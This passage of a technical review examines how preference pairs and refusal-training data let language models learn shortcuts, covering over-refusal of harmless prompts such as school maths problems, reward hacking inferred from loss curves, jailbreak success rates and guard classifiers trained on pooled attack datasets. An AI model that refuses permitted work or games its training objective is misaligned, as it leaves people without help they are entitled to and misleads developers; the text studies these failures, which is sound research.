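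The judge can add to the asymmetry. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, tests whether AI annotators treat their own model family differently. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's and Claude Haiku 4.5's annotations of answers from ten models, covering 40 traits. Replacing the Gemini annotator with the Claude one lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. These shifts are small and concern traits more than overall preference, but they show that which model wrote an answer can affect its label even when all models are compared on equal terms.

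Pairs from a single model avoid most of this. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, and a person or a reward model picks the better one in each pair. Both answers then have the same general style, though they may differ in length or number of apologies.

### Safety training with seven kinds of pairs

Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of models that write the answers affects safety. They took six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then built seven sets of preference pairs, each in a different way, for 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and trained every model on each set with DPO. They gave the trained models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection for testing whether attacks get past a model's safety training. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as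 a successful attack.

The table shows the attack success rate in per cent. An "own" answer is one by the model in training.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset; own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's answer; own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
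| Larger open model's answer; own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best and worst from eleven models, including GPT-4o | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best and worst of own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 56% of the requests after training on pairs that set GPT-4o's answers against its own, and to 16% after training on pairs in which it wrote both answers. Across the six models, the rate of harmful answers averaged around 55% for the three methods in the top rows and 14% for self-generated pairs. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF.

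The gap is striking, but the two sets of pairs differ in how the answers were labeled as well as in who wrote them. In the GPT-4o pairs, GPT-4o's answer was always labeled as better, even if the model's own answer was a good refusal. In the self-generated pairs, a reward model compared several answers and picked the best and the worst. Training on the GPT-4o pairs may therefore have pushed the models away from refusals that they already gave. Such a fault in the labels could do damage even if the models never used GPT-4o's style as a shortcut.

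The two ranked pools are a fairer comparison, because a reward model picked the best and worst answers there too. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 26% and 30% with the pools and 16% with self-generated pairs. With only 100 requests, a ten-point difference in one model could be chance, but self-generated pairs did better than both pools for all six models. Their average rate was 14%, compared with 28% for the smaller pool and 22% for the larger. On this evidence, mixing answers from different models raises the rate by about 8 to 14 percentage points, not 40.

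Even this smaller difference may have another cause. Other models wrote most of the answers in the pools, so the pairs were largely off-policy. A model might learn less about its own mistakes from other models' answers, whether or not an answer's source predicts its label. Wang and colleagues also describe a version in which the reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. Comparing it with the version in which GPT-4o's answer is always preferred would isolate the effect of the labels, but their full table of safety results doesn't include the reward-model version.

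The ranking also depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second, cruder rate that counts an answer as harmful if it lacks stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the eleven-model pool did as well as self-generated pairs for Llama-3.1 and better for the other five models. A likely reason is that models trained on their own answers refused in less standard words. GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable, but the advantage of self-generated pairs is less certain than it appears from the main figures.

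General ability hardly changed. In separate runs with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, Wang and colleagues tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. For each base model, the average scores from the different kinds of pairs were within about two percentage points of each other. Some individual scores differed more. Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, after training on GPT-4o pairs and 47% with the original pairs, but it gained 11 points on TruthfulQA. A developer who looked only at the averages would have no reason to suspect the data.

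#### Signs of a shortcut

The loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps on GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high on self-generated pairs. The formulas predict a rapid fall when one feature separates every pair. Wang and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as reward hacking, in which a model meets the training objective without doing what the developer wanted.

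They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all the chosen answers close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0. On the self-generated pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Human preferences between similar answers are even harder to predict from the text. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. Developers should be suspicious of a preference dataset that a simple classifier can sort almost perfectly.

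Separability doesn't prove there is a shortcut, though. If all the chosen answers were refusals and all the rejected ones gave instructions for a crime, a classifier could separate them by the property the developer cares about. Across all the models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest at moderate separability. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs teach superficial patterns, while pairs whose answers are too hard to tell apart may have weak or contradictory labels.

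Wang and colleagues then tried to find the responsible cue. They worked with the pairs that set a human-chosen answer against the model's own, for which the attack success rate was 51%:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Stray formatting, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

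None of these changes helped much. The writer's style could still be the cue, because the classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* recognised writers even without formatting. But the cue remains unidentified, and the controls did not cover the GPT-4o pairs. In those pairs, the writer predicts the label, and the models trained on them did badly on a safety test. They plausibly did badly because they used the writer's style, but only the loss curves and the linear classifier support this explanation.

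### Reward models that learn the wrong rule

A small experiment by Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, gives a clearer view of a reward model learning a shortcut. The task was to pick the odd one out from five foods. In one training set, four of the foods were always desserts and the fifth was something else. The correct rule is to pick the item that doesn't belong with the others, but "pick whatever isn't a dessert" gives the same answer every time. Wu and Choudhury call this the "not the source category" rule. (Their "source" is the training category. It has nothing to do with who wrote an answer.)

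They then tested the reward model on lists in which four foods came from a different category, such as fruit. Over all 20 combinations of five food categories, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 31.8%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Someone who strictly followed the "not a dessert" rule would get about 15% on the fruit lists, because in a quarter of them the correct answer is a dessert, which the rule forbids, and in the rest the rule allows all five items equally. So the reward models had learned only a little of the right rule.

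A reward model trained on vegetables scored 70.8% on fruit, while one trained on fruit scored 9.1% on snacks. Wu and Choudhury's method raised the average to 55.9%. It adds unlabelled examples from the new category and trains the language model to represent the two categories so similarly that a second network can't tell the representations apart. They point out that this can also fail, because a model could match fruit in one dataset with vegetables in the other and keep the wrong rule.

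#### Reward models and writing style

Reward models in use show signs of favoring text from certain language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the leading one on RewardBench 2. They collected 4,800 answers by 24 language models to real users' prompts. For each answer, they measured the text's probability under a particular language model and subtracted its median probability under nine others. A high result means the text resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

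The correlation between this resemblance and the reward was weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in size depending on the reward model. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with the styles of some individual language models, some positive and some negative. That corresponds to roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

Some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality. If a good model writes in a recognisable way, answers that resemble its writing will tend to be better, and the study did not hold quality fixed. It also did not trace the preferences to particular training pairs. Fein and colleagues think the likely cause is that reward models learn the styles of the models that wrote their training data, since the same model families are common in public preference datasets. They reduced biases towards length and confident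 wording by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations, but they class the preference for particular styles as a bias that such a simple correction cannot fix, because style is entangled with content.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and links such biases to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in training data. Language models also differ in how structured and how long their answers are, so a reward model that favours structure and length will favour some models' answers over others'.

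Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the choice of that model also matters. According to Fein and colleagues, earlier work by Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available chat model, by reinforcement learning. Most reasonably accurate reward models gave similarly good results, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the chat model, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may be part of the reason.

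#### What optimising the reward does

A small preference for a style can cause a large change in behaviour. The formula for the best possible model, π*, multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to any answer with a certain stylistic feature, and β is 0.1. Between two equally good answers, the odds shift towards the one with the feature by a factor of e³, or about 20. A feature that originally appeared in 10% of answers would appear in about 69%.

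Once every answer has the mark, the bonus stops affecting the model, just as a feature shared by both answers in a pair cancels out. But the reward stays inflated, so a developer who compares two chatbots by their average reward could prefer the one with the familiar style, though its answers are no better. The bonus can also outweigh quality, since an answer in the familiar style that is worse by 0.2 on the same scale still gets the higher total reward.

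DPO has no separate reward model for developers to inspect, so a preference for one model's writing may show up only in the trained model's answers. Developers of open models have had to look for such effects after training. For example, researchers traced undesired behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data.

### When answers from different models help

Nested pairs can also work well. Geng and colleagues generated all their chosen answers with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and all their rejected answers with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and nobody judged the answers. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on about 265,000 of these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 data, which uses much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o scores, gave 63.0.

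The 3-billion-parameter model was no better overall than the model in training, so imitation can't explain the gain. Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is good. In a smaller experiment, they paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and trained the larger model to prefer its own. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. An answer's source predicted its label equally well in both cases, so the direction of the quality difference must have mattered.

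In another test, which comes close to breaking the nesting, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to relabel the Qwen pairs. It preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them, so the smaller model's answer no longer always lost. Training on the new labels gave an average score of 62.9, close to the original 63.4, which suggests that complete nesting did little or no harm on these benchmarks.

Pools of many writers can help too, depending on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pairs from UltraFeedback's mixed pool with pairs that the model in training had written itself. The same preference model labelled both sets, which avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4o comparison in *More is Less*. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, with a correction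 for length:

| Model | Before training | After mixed-pool pairs | After own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, second round after mixed-pool pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Llama-3 learned more from its own answers than from the pool. Zephyr learned more from the pool at first, but after one round of training on it, Zephyr too learned more from its own answers. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that rarely produces good answers can't learn much by comparing its own bad ones, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can produce good answers, it learns more by comparing those.

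They turned this into a rule for choosing data. The preference model compares the model's own answers with the pool's, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. The rule picked the better training data for eight of the nine starting points in their main experiments. The exception was Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers.

Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3 had written both answers. These pairs were off-policy but contained no differences in style between models. They raised Zephyr's score to 13.5% in the first round, almost the same as its own answers did, and to 29.3% in the second, closer to the result for its own answers than to the result for the pool. Being off-policy was evidently not the main problem with the pool. A shortcut based on which model wrote each answer could explain why the pool did worst in the second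 round, but so could the lower quality of its answers. The pool clearly did best in the first round, so any shortcut can't have done too much harm then.

### What could reconcile the results

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Sun and colleagues tested helpfulness but not safety. Geng and colleagues tested safety in an appendix, where the score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 for the model with the best benchmark average. Its score for refusing plainly unsafe requests stayed at about 96. Wang and colleagues likewise found stable general scores and large differences under attack. Mixed pairs may therefore help general ability while harming safety.

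What the two writers differ in is probably important too. Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the student and its two teachers are linear classifiers, each described by a vector of weights (θ). On average, training moves the student in the direction

θ_c / |θ_c| − θ_r / |θ_r|

where θ_c belongs to the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and θ_r to the one that supplies the rejected labels. The student moves along the whole difference between them, including any part that has nothing to do with quality. Geng and colleagues prove that it still improves if the useful part of the difference outweighs the teachers' errors that line up with its own. With many dimensions and randomly chosen teachers, errors rarely line up, although training for too long can still do harm. Real language models share data and training methods, so their errors may line up more often.

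This may partly explain the jailbreak result. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, with a resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1, so preferring its answers could pass on that weakness along with its better mathematics. But in the Llama pairs, the larger model was more resistant (80.5 against 74.4), and training on those pairs still lowered the student's score from 90.1 to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts are partly responsible, since training on the official Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1.

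A third difference is whose answers are rejected. The worst-performing sets in *More is Less* always rejected the model's own answers, whereas Geng and colleagues' main experiment rejected answers from another, weaker model. They also found that Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid behaviour better than its own. A safety-tuned model could suffer in a similar way if its training pairs reject its own sound refusals.

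An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same prompts and judge to build three sets of preference pairs. In the first set, GPT-4o's answer would always beat the answer from the model in training. In the second, each model would win half the time. In the third, both answers would come from GPT-4o, which would show the effect of off-policy text without any difference between writers. If the quality gap between answers were the same in all three sets, and jailbreaks succeeded much more often after training on the first set than on the other two, the writer's style would be the likely cause. None of these studies made that comparison.

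## Refusal training with harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections

Refusal training pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. The two sets of prompts usually come from separate collections, with the harmless ones often drawn from a general instruction dataset such as Alpaca. The sets can differ in topic as well as style, unlike the two answers in a preference pair, so the model has more cues to which collection a prompt came from.

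Harmless prompts usually far outnumber harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a common recipe with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 red-team prompts, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The recipe comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), which warned that too many safety examples lead to exaggerated caution and found that a prompt's form (instruction, question or opinion) strongly affects how safe the response is.

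### The refusal-training loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, answer)

Here ℓ is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the target reply, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used α = 0.2, with 256 harmful examples and a set of Alpaca prompts.

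This loss contains no term for harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" Only the fakery is objectionable, but because the target reply is a refusal, the model can also learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of the request, which are asking for help and making a video.

The strength of that evidence depends on the harmless set. Suppose 20% of the harmful prompts begin with "Can you help me" and only 1% of the harmless ones do. The phrase then multiplies the odds of a refusal by 20, according to the log-odds formula given earlier. If making videos is also five times as common a topic among the harmful prompts, the odds of refusing "Can you help me make a holiday video?" are multiplied by 100. Both factors would be 1 if the phrase and the topic were equally common in both sets.

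A model could also learn the reverse rule and answer only prompts that resemble the harmless collection. In training, this gives the same results as refusing only prompts that resemble the harmful collection. The two rules differ on prompts that resemble neither collection, such as a long maths problem, which the model would refuse under the reverse rule but answer under the other.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, demonstrated this kind of shortcut by rewording prompts to models that answer questions about images. The models had been fine-tuned on VLGuard, a safety dataset in which only unsafe training queries began with "Share". One fine-tuned model refused 4.5% of safe test queries as originally worded, and 91.8% of the same queries when reworded to begin with "Share". Before fine-tuning, the model refused 0.4% of each version. The experiment shows that a harmless word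 can make a model refuse most safe queries if the word predicts the label in training. It doesn't show that separate sources caused the imbalance, because VLGuard is a single dataset.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues call the harmless remnants of harmful prompts *refusal triggers*. To extract them, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events but remove the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. They gave GPT-4o the rewritten prompt, and if it didn't answer helpfully, they repeated the extraction.

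GPT-4o also rephrased each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. At level 3, the filing-cabinet request became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

Xue and colleagues then measured how often two models refused these harmless prompts. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3, modified to refuse very little. The other was the chat version of Llama 2, which they trained with a variant that puts each refusal after a few words of agreement.

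| Harmless prompts | Llama 3, before training | Llama 3, α = 0.2 | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fall as the prompts move away from the training examples, as they should if the model has attached refusal to the remnants. But the rephrased prompts may also simply sound less suspicious. Llama 2 refused far fewer of the level 3 prompts even before this training, so some of its later fall has nothing to do with the training set. Llama 3 barely distinguished the levels beforehand, which makes its fall from 71% to 45% better evidence. (With α = 1, where the harmless examples don't count at all, Llama 3 refused at least 96% of the prompts at every level. A model that never practises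 answering will probably refuse nearly anything.)

Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the model's internal activations, in Llama 2 trained with α = 1. For each harmless query from Koala, a collection of everyday chat requests, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. They measured similarity by the cosine between activations at the last token, averaged over layers from the fifteenth onwards. The queries that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

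They consider this strong evidence that triggers cause over-refusal, but it is weaker than they think. The activations come from the trained model, which refused about 95% of the triggers. By the last token of the prompt, the activations probably already reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so any two prompts it refuses will have similar activations. They could have avoided this problem by measuring similarity before training and using it to predict which queries the model would later refuse.

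### Matched harmless prompts

If the harmless set lacks the triggers, the obvious remedy is to put them in. Xue and colleagues paired 248 harmless prompts based on the triggers with helpful answers and used them in place of about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The results for the uncensored Llama 3 were:

| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | |
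| Koala, everyday requests | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM-8K, school maths problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard set, harmless prompts that look harmful | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
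| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched prompts did much better than a harmless set roughly 90 times as large. Xue and colleagues tested four combinations of model and training method on these five harmless tests. In their tables, over-refusal with matched prompts ended above the level before training in 16 of the 20 comparisons, equal to it in two and below it in two. These results mostly contradict their claim that the method brings refusals below that level.

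The maths result is the most striking, because a school maths problem has almost nothing in common with a harmful request. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" are dangerous in one context and ordinary in another, which might explain the database queries but hardly the maths. The reverse rule, answering only what resembles Alpaca, fits better because a model that followed it would refuse a maths problem for being unfamiliar. A model trained on matched prompts can't use unfamiliar style to tell harmful from harmless, so it is more likely to learn to detect harm.

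However, 95.75% is an extreme case. With Alpaca as the harmless set, an uncensored Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the same maths problems and Llama 2 refused 51%. Llama 3 refused none when trained with reinforcement learning. The 2024 work that used α = 0.2 also took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, and its model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, so that model can't have been refusing most ordinary requests. This may be partly because the model being trained had written its own answers to the harmless prompts.

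#### The cost in safety

Matched prompts also made the models somewhat easier to attack. For Llama 3, the attack success rate on SorryBench rose from 1.36% with Alpaca to 7.95% with matched prompts. The largest increase came with reinforcement learning, from 8.22% to 25.33%. These comparisons favor Alpaca, since a model that refuses almost everything will resist almost every attack. Still, a developer would have to decide whether answering 25% of SorryBench's harmful prompts is acceptable.

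#### Two weaknesses in the comparison

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They used the same search to calculate the attack success rate, so a harmless evasion without those phrases counted as a successful attack. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, argue that keywords can't reliably identify partial refusals or answers that open with a safety warning. But keywords can work very well on short replies. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), humans checked 504 responses and found that a keyword detector had missed three refusals and raised no false alarms. Miscounting could move some figures in the table by several points, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 96% and 1%.

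The two harmless sets also differ in size as well as source. Another of Xue and colleagues' experiments largely deals with this. They replaced the matched prompts with the level 2 or level 3 rephrasings, which should leave the size about the same, and tested Llama 3 again:

| Harmless training set | Koala prompts refused | Attack success rate on SorryBench |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 21.11% | 7.95% |
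| Level 2 rephrasings | 54.56% | 3.46% |
| Level 3 rephrasings | 60.34% | 4.23% |
| Alpaca | 57.22% | 1.36% |

The level 3 set did no better on Koala than Alpaca did, so the benefit came from the harmless examples being close to the harmful ones, not from having few of them.

### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the base model rather than the training set. When a model takes a training step on one prompt, x, its probability of refusing another prompt, x′, changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x), which they calculate from the model's gradients on the two prompts. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about killing a Python process, and that it stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the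 lookalikes.

This is compatible with an explanation based on sources. Refusals spread further to prompts that are more similar to the harmful training prompts, and harmless training prompts can limit that spread. Ordinary Alpaca prompts are less similar to the lookalikes, so they limit it only weakly.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is an extra stage before safety training. They used 250 lookalikes from XSTest, a hand-written test of over-refusal, and 500 red-team prompts, and trained the earlier layers of the model to give the two groups different activations. They compared this with simply adding the lookalikes to the ordinary training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

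| Measure | Standard recipe | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts answered (also used in training) | 66% | 74% | 93% |
| OR-Bench prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| PHTest prompts answered | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Win rate for answer quality against the standard recipe | 50% | 49.9% | 45.8% |

The contrastive stage helped more than adding the same lookalike prompts directly. For Llama-3-8B, adding the prompts left the OR-Bench figure at 59%, while the contrastive stage raised it to 85%. The contrastive stage barely reduced safety, but it lowered answer quality somewhat.

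The contrastive data is itself nested, because all the lookalikes came from XSTest and all the harmful prompts came from red-teamers. The model could therefore have learned only to separate the two collections, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it learned more. XSTest also contains harmful prompts, and a model that had only learned to recognise XSTest couldn't have told these from the harmless ones. In tests on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety training after the contrastive stage raised the probability of refusing XSTest's harmful prompts, while the probability of refusing its harmless prompts stayed stable.

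### Paired political prompts

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about politics. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political prompts, its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9% to 85%. Its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, most of which have nothing to do with politics, also rose from 2% to 74%.

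To help models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a generator turned each harmful training prompt into a pair on the same topic, such as a harmful request for propaganda and a harmless request for facts. Because the same generator wrote both, its style can't reveal the label. In tests on 1,539 new pairs, adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

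They later used only harmless prompts for which a classifier had confirmed that the model's training answer was not a refusal. At a later point in training, these verified prompts cut harmless-side refusals from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Harmful-side refusals fell by three or four percentage points. The improvement did not extend to XSTest, where over-refusal stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and went from 18.0% to 19.2% for the DeepSeek model. These runs already included 5,000 general harmless examples, so there was less over-refusal left to reduce elsewhere than there was with Xue and colleagues' matched prompts. A developer may need matched prompts for every topic where over-refusal matters.

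The source of the answers seems to matter too. In López-Ávila and colleagues' data, the model being trained had written its own refusals, but the general harmless answers originally came from an external dataset. Replacing these with verified answers that the model wrote to nearly the same prompts lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in unsafe responses. This is consistent with the model having learned a shortcut based on who wrote the reply, but the change also added verification, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two. Repeating runs with another random seed changed XSTest results by up to eight points, so the first drop is only slightly larger than the noise.

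Harmless prompts can match harmful ones in style as well as topic. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framings, and pairs them with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse because of the framing alone.

### Harmful requests in an ordinary style

The same shortcut can also make a model too permissive when a harmful request is written in the style of the harmless collection. Chen and colleagues found models that refused nearly every unsafe query as originally worded but answered many of them after small wording changes that left the harm intact.

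Ordinary safety tests can miss a model's reliance on the style of red-team prompts, because their harmful prompts often resemble those used in training. Such a model would probably have a low attack success rate on these tests, together with high over-refusal. Testing it on harmful requests in everyday language would help show whether it recognises anything beyond that style.

### How much over-refusal comes from the source

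The separate collections can't be the whole explanation for over-refusal, because changing only the replies has a large effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts fixed and edited the replies to the harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on replies that opened with a stock refusal followed by a reason. When the replies gave only the reason, it answered 71%, which cut over-refusal by about half. The share of harmful prompts it complied with stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

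The stock opening needn't even express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. A likely explanation is that a fixed opening works like a class label. The model can lower its loss by predicting the opening words from any cue in the prompt, whereas a reason specific to the request forces it to use what the request is about. (Refusal wording can mislead classifiers as well, since some guard models treat it as a sign that a response is safe, according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).)

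Kim and Kim also tied the stock refusal to single words. When it appeared only in replies to harmful prompts containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless queries containing that word, down from 88%. When the refusal was tied to one of four other words instead, the figure stayed between 88% and 90%. The drop is eight of 50 queries, but it illustrates well how the source of the prompts supplies the cues and the form of the replies affects how strongly the model relies on them.

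Some apparent over-refusal also reflects reasonable disagreement about harm. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to judge a sample of supposedly harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set. A majority considered about half of the prompts harmful, and opinion was close to evenly divided on 32%. Llama-3.1-8B refused more than half of the sample, but refusals of prompts that most people considered harmless made up only 13% of the sample. XSTest's harmless labels were much less disputed, with an average of 17% of people judging each harmless prompt harmful.

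Even though some prompts are ambiguous, a model can be safe without often refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% to 40.70%, with essentially no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.16% of the harmful ones. The older tests are mostly too easy for newer models, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found them close to saturated for six models.

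Xue and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how many of Llama 3's refusals came from the choice of harmless examples. With Alpaca as the harmless set, safety training raised refusals on every harmless test. The matched prompts removed 99% of that rise for maths problems, 95% for database queries, 69% for Koala and about half for the OR-Bench hard set. School maths problems are harmless, so those refusals were mistakes, and nearly all of them came from a poor choice of harmless examples. On OR-Bench, the model trained with matched prompts still refused 59%, but a model that refused exactly the prompts that most people in Zhang and colleagues' study considered harmful would refuse about half. We don't know whether Llama 3 refused those same prompts, because neither study compared the model's refusals with people's judgements prompt by prompt.

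## Safety classifiers trained on pooled attack and benign datasets

Many developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and also add a guard model, a classifier that screens the chatbot's prompts or answers. The classifier has to recognise very different attacks, such as an open request for dangerous information, a request disguised as fiction or code, and instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will later read (*prompt injection*). No single dataset covers all of these, so developers pool many.

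Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, released a very large pool called JailbreakDB, which they assembled from datasets published alongside earlier work on attacks and defences:

| Label | Sources | Prompts | Average per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 48 | 445,752 | about 9,300 |
| Benign | 14 | 1,094,122 | about 78,000 |

At least one collection, DAN, includes benign prompts as well as the in-the-wild jailbreaks it is known for. But most attack datasets are built to contain only attacks, so a pool like this will tend to be close to nested.

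JailbreakDB records the source of every prompt, so a developer can count prompts by label and source before training. But the recorded source can be a dataset, an attack method or a collection merged from several others, so a source that seems to supply both classes may combine two single-class sources. Hong and colleagues advise people testing defences to draw attack prompts as evenly as possible from the sources and to report results for each source. Even sampling stops a few large sources from dominating the results, but it doesn't add benign prompts to sources that contain only attacks.

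### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually shuffle the pool, train on about 80% of it and test on the rest. The chance that a source with n prompts is missing from the test set is 0.8ⁿ, which for 100 prompts is about one in five billion. So almost every source appears in both the training and test sets, in roughly the same proportions. If each source has only one class, a classifier that only recognises sources will get a perfect test score. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every example has been in a test set once, has the same flaw.

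In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much this matters. They used 27 datasets, 25 of which contain only attacks or only benign prompts. They trained several classifiers on part of 18 datasets, then tested them on the remaining prompts from those 18 and on nine datasets not used in training. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and prompt counts they report.

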